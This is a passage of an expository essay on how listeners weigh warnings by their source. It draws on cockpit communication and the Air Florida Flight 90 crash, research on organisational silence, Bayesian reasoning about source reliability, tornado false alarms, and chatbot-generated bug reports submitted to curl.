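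Fischer and Orasanu then asked 63 pilots to rate how well each kind of remark would work on them. Captains and first officers both preferred "I think we need to deviate right about now" to a command, even in dangerous situations. Captains even rated hints from first officers above commands from first officers. Both groups gave higher ratings to remarks that came with a reason, and did not find them any less direct. But the researchers had defined an effective remark as one that suited the problem "while maintaining a positive crew climate", which put commands at a disadvantage.

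Cockpit recordings suggest that what captains say they prefer is a poor guide to what they act on. Goguen, Linde and Murphy (1986), in *Crew Communications as a Factor in Aviation Accidents*, analysed transcripts from eight accidents and graded each remark on a four-point scale, from aggravated through direct ("Close the window") to highly softened ("Please, would you mind closing the window?"). Among 62 proposals that needed the captain's approval, those the captain did not take up were more softened on average. If softening made no difference, a gap that large would appear by chance less than 1% of the time.

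This is the best evidence here that tone affects action, because it comes from real decisions, but it doesn't prove that softening caused the rejections. A first officer may soften a suggestion because he is unsure of it, or because he sees that the captain has already decided. All eight flights also ended in accidents, so the transcripts leave out the many flights where a hint worked.

### Air Florida Flight 90

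One of the eight transcripts came from Air Florida Flight 90, which left Washington National Airport in heavy snow on 13 January 1982, about 50 minutes after the ground crew finished de-icing it. The first officer was flying. According to the NTSB's *Air Florida, Inc. Boeing 737-222, N62AF Collision with 14th Street Bridge* (1982), the pilots had left the engines' anti-ice system off, and ice had blocked the probes used to measure thrust. The thrust gauges therefore showed full takeoff power when the engines were producing much less.

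While they waited to take off, the first officer kept mentioning ice. He called de-icing "a losing battle" and said it gave a false feeling of security. In a paper included in Fischer's report, she and Orasanu suggest that he failed to persuade the captain because he only hinted at a problem. But he also told the captain that the wingtips would shed their ice as the plane gathered speed, which would have been reassuring. He did more than hint at one point, when he suggested checking the tops of the wings again. The captain replied that they would be going in a minute.

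As the plane accelerated, the first officer looked at an instrument and asked whether it seemed right, then said that it wasn't. The captain said it was right and called out 80 knots. The first officer disagreed again, then said "maybe it is". After the captain called 120 knots, about 24 seconds after the first question, the first officer said he didn't know. The plane barely climbed before it hit a bridge and fell into the Potomac River. The crash killed 74 of the 79 people aboard and four people on the bridge.

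The NTSB calculated that the crew could have stopped safely on the runway even from 120 knots. It concluded that the first officer had expressed his doubts clearly but not assertively, and that the captain had apparently chosen to ignore them. The first officer did not ask the captain to abandon the takeoff, a decision only the captain could make.

The first officer's phrasing is only part of the explanation, since "that's not right" is hard to misunderstand. The captain had little experience flying jets in winter. Both engines gave similar readings, and he may have thought the cold explained them. The controller had also asked the crew not to delay, because another plane was about to land. Nobody knows whether the captain would have listened to a fellow captain, so the evidence that he dismissed the warning because of who gave it is mixed at best. But when the first officer said "maybe it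 is", he gave the captain a reason to stop worrying.

### Training crews to be more assertive

The NTSB had already recommended in 1979 that airlines train junior crew members to be assertive and captains to involve them in decisions. The Federal Aviation Administration told its inspectors to urge airlines to provide this training but did not require it, and Air Florida put little or no emphasis on it. Such training later became a standard part of crew resource management, which teaches crews to share information and decisions.

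Many courses teach graded assertiveness, in which a speaker starts mildly and becomes firmer each time the listener fails to respond. One version is PACE (probe, alert, challenge, emergency). On Flight 90, a first officer using it might have asked whether the gauge looked right, then said that the engines were not giving full power, then told the captain to abandon the takeoff, and finally shouted "Stop!" The real first officer never reached the third step. He had only seconds, so he would have had to go through the steps very quickly or start with one of the firmer ones.

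CUSS, a similar scheme used in hospitals, has the speaker say "I am concerned", then "I am uncomfortable", then "this is a safety issue", and then "stop". Set phrases help with the dilemma because everyone has agreed in advance what they mean, so the listener doesn't have to guess how serious a polite colleague's concern is. After one of the simulated ward rounds, a nurse said hearing the words "I'm concerned" made people take the problem much more seriously. But listeners complained that the nurse had offered no solution, and Barlow and colleagues point out that schemes like PACE and CUSS do not usually include a recommendation.

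Eduardo Salas and colleagues reviewed 58 studies of crew resource management training in 2001 and found that trainees generally liked it, learned from it and often behaved differently in simulators. They could not establish whether it prevented accidents, which are too rare to compare easily. The training also covers much more than assertiveness, so these results do not show that the assertiveness part works. In a randomised trial that Daniel Raemer and colleagues published in 2016, anaesthetists who had attended a workshop on speaking up challenged colleagues no more than untrained ones did in a simulated operation.

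Getting people to speak up does not ensure that others act on what they say. Barlow and colleagues cite a study of operating theatres in which staff stated a concern and then asked for the other person's view, as many courses recommend. This led to more conversation, but listeners were less likely to act on the suggestion.

### When tone is evidence of danger

A speaker's tone is informative only if it changes with the danger. Suppose an engineer shouts on 50% of the days when something is wrong and 1% of the days when nothing is. She is fifty times as likely to shout when something is wrong, so her manager should take the shouting seriously. If a colleague shouts on half of all days, regardless of whether something is wrong, the manager learns nothing from his tone and has to listen to what he says.

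A soft tone can be just as uninformative, because first officers hint in dangerous situations as well as in safe ones. A captain who hears a hint should not assume that the danger is small. Goguen and colleagues found that crews spoke more directly in an emergency, but the researchers counted an emergency as starting only when the whole crew was paying attention to it, including the captain, who by then no longer needed the warning.

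A speaker may sound hesitant because they are being deferential or because they are unsure. If they are unsure, the listener is right to give the warning less weight. The quickest way to tell is to ask how sure the speaker is and what they would do.

Tone matters least when the listener can check the facts. Stewart's critics could have checked his facts whatever they thought of his manner, and Semmelweis's critics could have done the same despite the insults in his letters. The captain of Flight 90 could have checked his gauges without working out how worried his first officer was. The gauges for engine speed, exhaust temperature and fuel flow would all have been reading low, and the NTSB found no evidence that he had compared them.

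## Why do organisations stop hearing some people, and why do those people fall silent?

The captain of Flight 90 had one colleague to listen to and less than a minute to do it. Most organisations have years to notice a danger and many people who could point it out, yet warnings still fail. Some are ignored because people inside the organisation share a view of who is worth listening to, and others are never given because the people who could give them expect to be ignored or punished.

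### Barry Turner and the incubation of disasters

The British sociologist Barry Turner looked for the origins of disasters in the years before them. In *The Organizational and Interorganizational Development of Disasters* (1976), he compared the reports of public inquiries into a colliery waste tip that slid onto a school at Aberfan in Wales, a level crossing collision at Hixon in Staffordshire, and a fire at the Summerland leisure centre on the Isle of Man. He classified the events in each report and found that the same kinds of mistake had come before all three disasters. His book *Man-Made Disasters* (1978) extended the method to 84 British reports covering eleven years.

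Turner called the time before a disaster the incubation period. At the start, people hold accepted beliefs about what is dangerous and take precautions to match. Events that don't fit those beliefs then build up, and people either miss them or misread them. Eventually a trigger, such as heavy rain on an unstable tip, exposes the problem all at once. After the disaster and the rescue, people revise their beliefs, usually with the help of an inquiry. (Vaughan's normalisation of deviance describes one way in which incubation happens.)

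People miss warning signs partly because information is scattered and safety rules are out of date, and partly because they are reluctant to fear the worst. A smaller problem can draw attention away from a larger one. Turner also found that organisations had disregarded complaints from outsiders because staff assumed they knew more about their own hazards than any outsider could.

At Aberfan, an engineer for the local borough council wrote to the National Coal Board in 1963 about the danger of tipping coal slurry behind the school. In October 1966 the tip slid and killed 144 people, 116 of them children. The engineer had professional standing, but he did not work for the Coal Board. The Board seems to have discounted his warning because he was an outsider, though it also had no policy on keeping its tips stable, so a similar letter from one of its own engineers might have had no more effect.

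Barry Turner thought that whole organisations overlook the same things because their decision-makers coordinate partly by agreeing that "they will all neglect the same kinds of consideration" (quoted in *Barry Turner*, a retrospective article on his work). Outsiders have not joined in that agreement, so they may notice a neglected danger, but to insiders they seem to be missing the point. Turner added that powerful groups can officially decide which hazards count, putting anyone who sees a different hazard at a disadvantage.

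The American sociologist Charles Perrow pointed out that inquiries examine only the systems that failed, so Turner's method has the same selection problem as any collection of warnings that proved correct. Turner warned against using hindsight to judge decision-makers too harshly.

### Workers as outsiders

Organisations can also treat their own workers as outsiders. Tombs (1990), in *Piper Alpha*, applied Turner's ideas to the explosion of the North Sea oil platform in July 1988, which killed 167 people. He argued that managers in the industry treated workers and their unions as outside groups with no legitimate say in safety. Two union representatives had resigned from the platform's safety committee in 1983 because it was so ineffective. Only 37 of the 223 people aboard during the disaster worked for Occidental, which ran the platform. The rest worked for contractors, whose staff were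 less likely to have a union's support.

Some of Tombs's own evidence suggests that distrust of unions cannot be the whole explanation. Four months before the explosion, Occidental's facilities engineering manager reportedly told the company in a memo that the platform's fire defences were useless, but the memo achieved little. Tombs also wrote before the official inquiry had reported, and relied partly on newspaper accounts. Separately, he wrote that offshore workers were reportedly unwilling to mention safety at all, because they feared they would not find work in the industry again.

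### Morrison and Milliken's model

In *Organizational silence*, Morrison and Milliken (2000) try to explain why most of an organisation's staff might withhold what they know about its problems. According to *Sounds of Silence*, their shorter version of the paper, the process starts with managers, who like most people dislike hearing that they have got something wrong. They tend to ignore criticism, call it inaccurate or attack the critic's credibility. They also see criticism from subordinates as less accurate and less legitimate than criticism from their own bosses, which is source discount by rank.

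Managers may also believe, though they rarely say so, that employees are self-interested and can't be trusted, that senior managers know best, and that agreement is a sign of a healthy organisation.

Managers who think staff have little useful to say keep decisions at the top and see no point in surveys or other ways for staff to report problems. When someone objects to a planned change, these managers assume the person feels threatened by it or has not understood it. If they do ask for opinions, they tend to ask people who already agree with them.

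Staff then talk to one another and conclude that speaking up is dangerous, useless or both. They can easily overestimate the danger. If someone criticises a policy and soon afterwards misses a promotion, colleagues may decide that the criticism was the reason, and the story spreads whether or not it is true. Senior managers hear no complaints and take the silence for agreement. Employees who feel shut out become less committed and less trusting, so the managers' low opinion of them starts to look justified.

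Morrison and Milliken expected silence to be more common where senior managers have worked together for a long time, where many layers of management separate them from junior staff, and where they differ from those staff in sex, race or age. People tend to trust others who resemble them, so managers may be more suspicious of bad news from staff who are unlike them.

The 2000 paper was theoretical, and other researchers have since tested parts of it. *Antecedents and consequences of organisational silence* reports that employees' silence was related to the attitudes of supervisors and top managers and to the opportunities staff had to communicate. This fits the theory, but managers might also stop asking for opinions because nobody offers any.

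*Breaking the Silence Culture* compared 421 units of one multinational company in 24 countries. In countries where people show little deference to superiors, staff spoke up more where the company had formal schemes for involving them. In more deferential countries, these schemes made a difference only where staff also felt a strong climate of participation.

The claim about managers' fears has some experimental support. In 2014 Nathanael Fast, Ethan Burris and Caroline Bartel reported that managers who doubted their own ability to manage asked for less input, and that their staff spoke up less. The researchers then led some participants in an experiment to feel less capable as managers, and those participants became more defensive, asked for less input and thought worse of an employee who spoke up. Such a manager might resent criticism from anyone, so the result explains silence better than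 source discount.

A manager can hold a powerful post and still doubt that they are up to it, so these findings need not conflict with those of Tost and colleagues, who found that people ignored advice when they felt powerful. Power also affects whether people speak up. NYU Stern describes a laboratory experiment and two surveys by Morrison, Kelly See and Caitlin Pan, who found that feeling powerless was a major reason people withheld concerns.

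### Unspoken rules and the option of leaving

Some people keep quiet without weighing up the risks at all. Detert and Edmondson (2011), in *Implicit Voice Theories*, carried out four studies of the beliefs that employees take for granted about when speaking up is risky or inappropriate. They identified five:

- Don't criticise something that your boss may have helped to create.
- Don't speak without solid data or a solution.
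- Don't go over your boss's head.
- Don't embarrass your boss in front of others.
- Expect your career to suffer if you speak up.

Detert and Edmondson, quoted in Ragan's *5 reasons employees keep their mouths shut*, say that people who are reluctant to speak up sometimes feel "a sense of inappropriateness" rather than intense fear. A manager's promise not to punish anyone may do little to change these employees' behaviour, because they were not thinking about punishment.

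The rule that people need data or a solution before they speak up is the most dangerous one for safety. Early signs of danger are usually incomplete, so anyone who follows the rule may stay silent until the accident. But people have reason to follow it. When Roger Boisjoly broke it the night before the Challenger launch, NASA staff asked him for numbers he did not have.

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman argued that the members or customers of a declining organisation can either leave (exit) or stay and try to improve it (voice). He thought that loyalty gives voice more of a chance by making people slower to leave. Exit can alert managers to a problem, but the people who care most about quality may go first, leaving nobody to press the complaint. Voice also has more force when the speaker could leave. The tenants of Grenfell Tower could not easily switch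 landlords, so their complaints did not carry the threat of leaving.

### What employees told interviewers

For *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003) interviewed 40 full-time employees from industries such as consulting, finance and pharmaceuticals. Thirty-four had at least once felt unable to tell their bosses about a problem they considered important. Only about half felt generally comfortable speaking up. The employees most often kept quiet about a colleague or boss who was doing a bad job, and next most often about problems with how the organisation worked.

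The table shows what they feared would happen if they spoke.

| Expected result of speaking up | Interviewees who mentioned it |
|---|---|
| Getting a bad label, such as "troublemaker" | 30% |
| Damaging a relationship | 27.5% |
| Nothing would change | 25% |
| Punishment, such as losing a job or promotion | 22.5% |
| Upsetting or harming someone else | 20% |

Interviewees gave both danger and futility as reasons for silence, as the model predicts. But they worried at least as much about their reputations and working relationships as about formal punishment, and some kept quiet out of kindness. One man said nothing because he did not want to make his predecessor, who was about to retire, look bad. The order of the reasons means little because the group is so small that 30 per cent is twelve people and 22.5 per cent is nine.

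Thirteen interviewees also mentioned their own inexperience, short service or low rank. One explained that she was young and had an entry-level job. These interviewees kept quiet because they expected their standing to count against them. The counterfactual test cannot detect such cases, because they never spoke up. Some may also have been wrong about how their bosses would respond.

All 40 interviewees were part-time business students at one university who had volunteered for a study of speaking up. Two of the three interviewers had devised the model. Most of the problems the students described had nothing to do with physical danger.

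### Surveys of doctors, nurses and therapists

*Speaking up or remaining silent about patient safety concerns in rehabilitation* (Niederhauser and Schwappach, 2022) surveyed 471 staff at five Swiss rehabilitation clinics about the previous four weeks. In that time, 81 per cent had worried about a patient's safety. Most had spoken up at least once, but 41 per cent had also kept a specific concern to themselves, and 23 per cent had stayed silent when they had information that might have prevented an incident. The barrier they named most often was that speaking up would have no effect.

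The researchers found no significant difference in how often junior and senior staff withheld concerns, although they had expected junior staff to do so more. On a five-point frequency scale, staff with managerial duties averaged 1.4 and the rest 1.5. This seems to contradict the idea that low rank keeps people quiet.

This result should be read with caution. Schwappach and Niederhauser (2019), in *Speaking up about patient safety in psychiatric hospitals*, gave nearly the same questionnaire to 817 staff elsewhere in Switzerland and did find a significant difference, with managers averaging 1.2 and others 1.3. The gap is small in both surveys and about the same size. The two results are compatible because the larger survey could detect a gap of that size more easily.

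The surveys also measured rank by asking whether someone had managerial duties. By that measure, a doctor who manages nobody ranks below a head nurse. When Niederhauser and Schwappach compared professions instead, nurses and therapists in the rehabilitation clinics averaged 1.6 for withholding concerns, compared with 1.1 for doctors, although only 24 doctors took part.

The same staff also read a story about a senior doctor who failed to disinfect his hands, and rated how likely they would be to speak up. Managers were more willing than other staff, averaging 5.0 against 4.1 on a seven-point scale in one version of the story and 5.9 against 5.1 in the other. The question about the previous four weeks covered colleagues of every rank, while both versions of the story involved a senior doctor. Staff may speak freely to their equals and hesitate mainly when the person at fault outranks them.

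Schwappach and Gehring (2014), in *Silence That Can Be Dangerous*, found something similar among 1,013 cancer-care staff, mostly nurses. They randomly varied details of the stories, such as who had made the mistake and who was watching. Staff were least likely to speak up in two versions where a senior doctor forgot to disinfect his hands. Across all the stories, the odds that managers would speak up were 1.71 times those of other staff. If 80 per cent of other staff would speak up, about 87 per cent of managers would. Both groups rated the danger to the patient about equally, but those without managerial duties felt more uncomfortable about mentioning it.

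Formal rank does not always decide who feels able to speak up. Okuyama, Wagner and Bijnen (2014) reviewed 26 studies in *Speaking up for patient safety by hospital-based health care professionals*. One study described junior doctors who relied on experienced nurses and felt unable to refuse their requests, even when they strongly disagreed.

All these surveys rely on what people report about themselves, and silence is hard to check because observers cannot see what someone leaves unsaid. Only 32 per cent of the staff invited answered the rehabilitation survey, and 23 per cent answered the psychiatric one. People with strong feelings about speaking up may have been more likely to reply, or those most afraid of their managers less likely. The surveys also missed anyone who had already resigned in frustration.

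The percentages can also mislead. A nurse who notices ten problems and mentions nine counts among the 41 per cent who withheld a concern, while a colleague who notices nothing counts as never silent. In the psychiatric hospitals, nurses reported staying silent more often than doctors did, but they also reported having more worries and speaking up more often.

Surveys also can't show that the silence did harm, because researchers did not check whether the withheld concerns were correct, and nobody knows whether a manager would have acted on them. Okuyama and colleagues found only a few studies that directly examined whether speaking up made patients safer.

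### How one dismissal silences other people

A manager who dismisses one person's warning also affects everyone who hears about it. One person interviewed by Milliken and colleagues kept quiet because a colleague had raised the same issue and the boss had replied, "you got what you deserved". Another had complained, heard that he was becoming a troublemaker, and turned into what he called a "yes man". Timnit Gebru similarly told colleagues at Google that no one would listen.

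After a warning is publicly dismissed, fewer people are likely to support the next one. Suppose ten technicians have noticed a fault and each has an even chance of mentioning it. Their manager will hear from about five of them. If a public dismissal cuts each person's chance of speaking up to one in ten, the manager will hear from about one, and an equally serious fault will look like one person's obsession.

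The other nine may have noticed the problem and kept quiet, so the manager would often be mistaken to assume they had looked and seen nothing wrong. Of the 34 interviewees who had kept quiet about a problem, 26 indicated that colleagues also knew about it and were uncomfortable raising it.

A label can isolate the speaker further. Milliken and colleagues speculate that once people call a colleague a troublemaker, they hear his questions in meetings as attempts to cause trouble. They leave him out of discussions and cooperate with him less, which makes it harder for him to do his job well. His next warning then comes from someone with a reputation for complaining and a poor record, so the organisation can create a source discount against a person who faced none when he first spoke.

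None of these studies followed an organisation through the whole cycle, so the evidence for it is piecemeal. People also do not always fall silent. At OceanGate, the director of engineering and a contractor both raised concerns after the company fired David Lochridge. It is unknown how many of their colleagues shared their doubts but kept quiet.

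## When is it reasonable to discount a warning because of its source?

A manager who wants to hear about danger still has good reason to give less weight to warnings from people known to raise false alarms. How much less depends on how often they warn when there is danger and how often they warn when there is none.

### Two sources and Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a piece of evidence should change a belief. The arithmetic is simplest with odds, meaning the probability that the danger is real divided by the probability that it is not:

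odds after the warning = odds before the warning × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the warning is if the danger is real than if it is not.

Suppose 2 per cent of the machines in a factory have a dangerous fault, so the odds that any one machine is dangerous are 2 to 98, or 1 to 49. Source A warns about 80 per cent of the dangerous machines and 10 per cent of the safe ones, which gives its warnings a likelihood ratio of 8. After a warning from A, the odds are 8 to 49, a probability of 14 per cent. Source B also warns about 80 per cent of the dangerous machines, but it warns about 40 per cent of the safe ones. Its likelihood ratio is only 2, so a warning from B raises the probability to 3.9 per cent. The table shows the same calculation for 1,000 machines.

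| | Source A | Source B |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings about the 20 dangerous machines | 16 | 16 |
| Warnings about the 980 safe machines | 98 | 392 |
| Chance of danger after a warning | 14% | 3.9% |
| Chance of danger if the source looked and said nothing | 0.5% | 0.7% |

B catches as many dangerous machines as A, but its warnings deserve less belief because it gives four times as many false alarms. Even A's warnings are usually wrong, since 98 of the 114 are about safe machines. That happens whenever danger is rare. An owner who counted only A's mistakes might stop listening to a very useful source.

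Whether to act also depends on the costs. If an inspection costs 1, always finds the fault and saves a loss of 100, it pays whenever the chance of danger is above 1 per cent. The chance was above that before anyone spoke, and B's bare warning puts it well above, so the owner should inspect every machine unless A or B has looked at it and said nothing. If an inspection cost 3, the owner would inspect only after a warning, and B's would be enough. At a cost of 5, only A's warning would justify an inspection. The owner could then reasonably apply a source discount, inspecting when A gives a warning but not when B does.

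Real listeners seldom know these percentages. They guess from a few encounters or from the reputation of the speaker's group, and a wrong guess can last a long time. An owner who thinks B is unreliable, and so never inspects the machines B names, will not find out if B improves.

Hahn, Harris and Corner (2009), in *Argument Content and Argument Source*, model how a listener can allow for doubt about a source. In their model, a report depends on both whether the claim is true and whether the source is reliable, and the listener averages over the possibilities. Suppose a newcomer is equally likely to be as reliable as A or to warn about half of all machines, whatever their condition. On average, the newcomer would warn about 65 per cent of the dangerous machines and 30 per cent of the safe ones, a likelihood ratio of about 2.2. The newcomer's warning therefore deserves about as much belief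 as B's until the owner knows more.

The model also predicts that the strength of a claim and the reliability of its source multiply rather than add. Strong evidence from a reliable person should change a listener's mind a great deal, but even the most dramatic report should change nothing if it comes from someone who warns at random. In two experiments, Hahn and colleagues found that people's judgements of arguments followed this pattern. People who discount an alarming claim from a doubtful source may therefore be reasoning quite well, if they have good grounds for the doubt.

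### When the evidence makes the source irrelevant

Now suppose that A and B can each hand over a photograph of a crack, and that such a photograph is 20 times as probable for a dangerous machine as for a safe one. If the owner can examine the photograph, and would learn nothing more from knowing who took it, the odds that the machine is dangerous rise to 20 to 49, a probability of 29 per cent, whether A or B supplies it.

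The owner would be wrong to multiply by 8 as well on the grounds that the photograph came from A. That would give 77 per cent, but it would count the crack twice, because the crack was A's reason for warning about the machine.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and AI researcher, made the general case in *Argument Screens Off Authority* (2007), using two scenarios. In the first, a famous geologist and a fourteen-year-old delinquent each make a surprising claim about rocks without giving reasons. Their listener, Arthur, thinks the geologist is 90 per cent likely to be right and the boy 10 per cent. In the second, David and Ernie make surprising claims about physics. David gives a detailed argument with references, while Ernie's depends on several leaps of faith, and Arthur prefers David's claim because David's argument is better.

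Arthur is reasonable both times, but Yudkowsky thinks the two kinds of evidence are not equal. Someone who knows only that a geologist believes a claim can still learn a lot from the geologist's reasons, while someone who already fully understands the reasons learns little from finding out that a geologist gave them.

Argument screens off authority, rather than the reverse, because the facts produce the evidence and the evidence produces the expert's opinion. The evidence is closer to the facts, and the opinion is a summary that leaves much of it out. But authority may be the better guide for a listener who can't follow the evidence. A patient who can't read an X-ray learns more from the radiologist's opinion than from the film.

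Evidence also makes its source irrelevant only if it includes everything the source knows. Yudkowsky accepts that authority never becomes wholly irrelevant in practice, partly because an expert is more likely to have heard of any counter-evidence. Roger Boisjoly had examined the sooty joints from the cold shuttle flight, and some of what he learned was not on Thiokol's charts, so managers who judged only the charts left out part of the evidence.

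The finance reviewers who judged a paper much more favorably under Vernon Smith's name than under Sabiou Inoua's had less excuse, because they could read the whole argument. A Nobel laureate's name might reassure a reviewer about what the manuscript could not show, such as how carefully someone had handled the data, but that hardly seems to justify so large a gap.

### Sources that choose what to show

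Evidence that others can inspect can still mislead if the person supplying it chose which parts to supply. Suppose a company wants to replace a rival's valve with its own. A dangerous valve fails 60 per cent of tests, and a safe one fails 5 per cent. If the company ran only one test and the rival's valve failed, the likelihood ratio is 12, which raises the probability that the valve is dangerous from 2 per cent to about 20 per cent.

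But perhaps the company ran 20 tests and showed the customer one failure. A dangerous valve would almost certainly fail at least once in 20 tests, and a safe one would do so 64 per cent of the time. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.6, and the chance that the valve is dangerous rises only to about 3 per cent. The customer can't discover this by studying the failed test, because nothing is wrong with that test. The company's interest in the sale is a good reason to ask how many other tests it ran.

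A maker's reassurances need the same treatment, since a company can run many tests of its own product and publish the ones it passed.

A source's commercial interest is a poor reason to discount evidence that someone else has checked. In *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero*, Fort (2026) was advertising his own security company. (CVEs are entries in a public catalogue of software flaws, and curl is a free program that transfers data over networks.) On 24 August 2026, curl's founder, Daniel Stenberg, had written that Anthropic's and OpenAI's tools could find nothing more to report. AISLE then ran its own system and sent 29 reports. Readers don't need to trust Fort that the six flaws are real, because the curl project assesses such reports itself. There is more reason to discount his suggestion that AISLE's tool is better than its rivals'. The company probably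 would not have written about a search that found nothing, so one success shows little about how the tools compare in general.

A source's interests can also make its warning more believable. A manufacturer loses money when it recalls its own product, so it seldom has a reason to invent a fault. Anthropic's warning about Claude Mythos Preview was harder to interpret, because holding back the model lost the company sales but also advertised the model.

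### When a personal attack is relevant

Logic textbooks usually treat an ad hominem argument, which attacks the speaker rather than the claim, as a fallacy. The Bayesian account is more lenient and counts a fact about the speaker as relevant if it changes how likely the speaker was to give the warning, either if the danger was real or if it was not.

*Because Hitler Did It!* (Harris, Hsu and Madsen, 2012) tested how people judge an extreme example, the argument that a policy is bad because Adolf Hitler favoured it. His support is evidence against a policy if he supported most bad policies of that kind and few good ones, but not if he was equally likely to support either. In three experiments, people's ratings of how convincing the argument was came close to what Bayes' rule prescribes. In the third, the researchers supplied the frequencies of his support for good and bad policies, so the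 match did not depend on participants' own opinions of his policies.

*Discounting testimony with the argument ad hominem* reports another experiment, which compared this approach with a theory that treats personal attacks as breaches of the rules of fair discussion. Those rules could not explain the results. People were extremely sensitive to whether an attack was relevant to the truth of the claim, and the paper describes it as very unlikely that they could ignore this even in a courtroom. The participants were weighing made-up arguments at leisure, so the findings may not apply to managers who have just heard that their project is dangerous.

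Denis Jenkinson's remark that Jackie Stewart was a beady-eyed little Scot fails the relevance test, because Scottish drivers are no more likely than others to complain about a safe circuit. Calling him a coward was slightly more relevant. A timid driver might complain about safe circuits, so timidity would weaken a claim that Spa was dangerous if he gave no evidence for it.

The label "troublemaker" is harder to judge, because people use it whether or not anyone has checked the person's reports. If a technician has reported twenty faults and inspectors found nothing wrong each time, his colleagues have learned something about his false alarms, but if nobody looked, they have learned only that he complains.

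### How a novice can choose between experts

Often the listener cannot follow the evidence. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a novice can reasonably decide which of two disagreeing experts to believe. He compares the novice to a juror hearing two conflicting eyewitnesses. The juror did not see the crime but can find out whether each witness was there and has good eyesight.

Goldman distinguishes people who are experts from people who merely have a reputation for it. A real expert has many more true beliefs about a subject than most people, and can also use them to answer new questions. A novice can't observe this directly, but Goldman suggests five kinds of evidence:

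- how well each expert argues and answers the other's objections
- how many other experts agree
- what those able to judge expertise think, including through qualifications
- each expert's interests and biases
- each expert's track record

Debating skill, qualifications and track records can all mislead a novice who is trying to judge an expert. A quick debater may beat a slow one who is right, and a board that hands out qualifications may share the mistakes of the people it approves. Track records look more promising because novices can check some predictions for themselves. Someone who knows no astronomy can't tell how an astronomer predicts an eclipse, but can look up on the day and see whether it happens. Novices often can't check a safety expert's predictions this way, because the disasters are rare and a good warning may prevent the one that would have proved it right.

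Goldman also warns against simply counting experts. If two independent sources as good as A both warn about a machine, the likelihood ratios multiply to 64, and the chance of danger rises from 2 to 57 per cent. If the second source repeats whatever the first one says, the chance stays at 14 per cent. Coady, in *When experts disagree*, agrees that counting is often a bad idea but argues that an opinion which depends on another can still add something. He has a point when people chose carefully whom to follow, because their choice is some evidence that the person they follow is reliable, even if they now repeat everything that person says.

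*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a later reply to Goldman, is more pessimistic about the novice's prospects. It describes two approaches, judging the issue oneself or judging the people, and finds the first extremely unpromising because experts have training that the novice lacks. That may be right when the novice has to settle on a belief, but someone who hears a safety warning often needs only to decide whether the danger is likely enough to justify a check. A director of OceanGate who could not tell whether Stockton Rush or David Lochridge was right about carbon fibre could still have seen that losing a hull with people in it would be worse than the expense of testing an empty one.

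### How often warnings are right

A listener needs some idea of how common real danger is, and famous cases are a very bad guide. Semmelweis, Boisjoly and Lochridge are well known because they were right. If officials ignored 1,000 warnings and 20 were correct, the inquiries and books would mostly be about those 20.

The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) is the second of two large reports on hazards such as lead in petrol, DDT and tobacco. The Nature Institute, quoting the report, says that early warnings about these hazards existed but nobody took preventive action. Because the cases were picked for that reason, they can show how warnings fail, but not how often warnings are right.

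Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner tried to correct for this in one of its chapters, *The precautionary principle and false alarms* (2013). They examined 88 cases in which governments had supposedly regulated a risk that turned out not to exist, and accepted only four as genuine false alarms: a blight on American maize, the sweetener saccharin, food irradiation, and swine flu in 1976, when the United States vaccinated more than 40 million people against an epidemic that never came. In many of the other cases, the risk was real or scientists had not yet settled the question. In others, no government had acted on the alarm, or the complaint was that regulators had replaced one risk with another.

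Hansen and Tickner collected accusations that a warning had been false, and found that most of the accusations did not hold up. That is useful against anyone who cites saccharin as typical of environmental regulation. But they did not sample warnings, so the figure of 4 in 88, or about 5 per cent, does not estimate how often warnings in general are false.

Their definition of a regulatory false alarm also excludes alarms that officials rightly ignored, because these led to no regulation. These cases matter most to someone deciding whether to believe a warning, and they would include most failed earthquake predictions. It is also very hard to prove that a substance does no harm, so a harmless one can remain unsettled for decades and never count as a false alarm. A critic of precaution could reasonably sort some of the 88 cases differently.

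The chapter still weakens a common argument for dismissing warnings, which cites a list of past scares that supposedly came to nothing. Anyone using such a list should first check whether those scares did come to nothing.

### False alarms and tornado deaths

Weather forecasting provides much better figures because forecasters record every warning and can usually find out whether a tornado followed. About three-quarters of American tornado warnings have been false alarms.

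False alarms do two kinds of harm. One is the time people spend responding to them. *The Time Cost of Tornado Warnings and the Savings with Storm-Based Warnings* estimates that Americans spent an average of 234 million hours a year under tornado warnings between 1996 and 2004, when forecasters warned whole counties at once. People far from any storm spent much of that time. The paper values the total at $2.7 billion a year, or between $11 and $12 an hour.

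The other possible harm is that people stop responding to warnings after repeated false alarms. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004. After allowing for other differences between the tornadoes, they found that more people died where a larger share of recent warnings had been false. A rise of one standard deviation in the false-alarm ratio, a fairly ordinary difference between one area and another, was associated with 12 to 29 per cent more deaths and 14 to 32 per cent more injuries.

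If forecasters give fewer warnings, they will miss more tornadoes. Simmons and Sutter found that the harm from extra false alarms about equaled the benefit of earlier warning, so trading one for the other would not save lives on its own. Forecasters later chose to accept more misses anyway. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* reported that their skill had not changed but they had raised the threshold for issuing a warning.

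A survey of the south-eastern United States in *Cry Wolf Effect* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) casts doubt on the obvious explanation for the extra deaths, that people had learned to distrust the warnings. Residents overestimated how accurate the warnings were, and their beliefs about how often warnings were false were unrelated to their county's actual record. The actual false-alarm ratio did not predict whether people said they took shelter. Oddly, people who believed that false alarms were more common were more likely to say they sheltered.

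Each study has a weakness. What people say they do in a tornado may differ from what they actually do, and deaths are a better measure of their behavior. But places with many false alarms may also have storms that are harder to forecast or houses that give less protection, and Simmons and Sutter could adjust only for differences they had data on. There is fairly good evidence that false alarms lead to more deaths, but mixed evidence that they do so by making people distrust the source.

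Most of these tornado warnings were false alarms, but it was still reasonable to heed them. A one-in-four chance of a tornado somewhere in the county is far higher than on an ordinary day, and spending half an hour in a basement is a minor inconvenience. Heeding them might not be reasonable for a hospital that has to move its patients.

### AI-written bug reports

A source's reliability can also change faster than its reputation. Billions of devices use curl, so a vulnerability in it (a flaw an attacker could exploit) can affect many people. In 2019 the project began paying outsiders who found vulnerabilities. By 2025 some people were asking chatbots to find flaws and submitting whatever the chatbots produced, including reports about functions that did not exist and crashes that had never happened.

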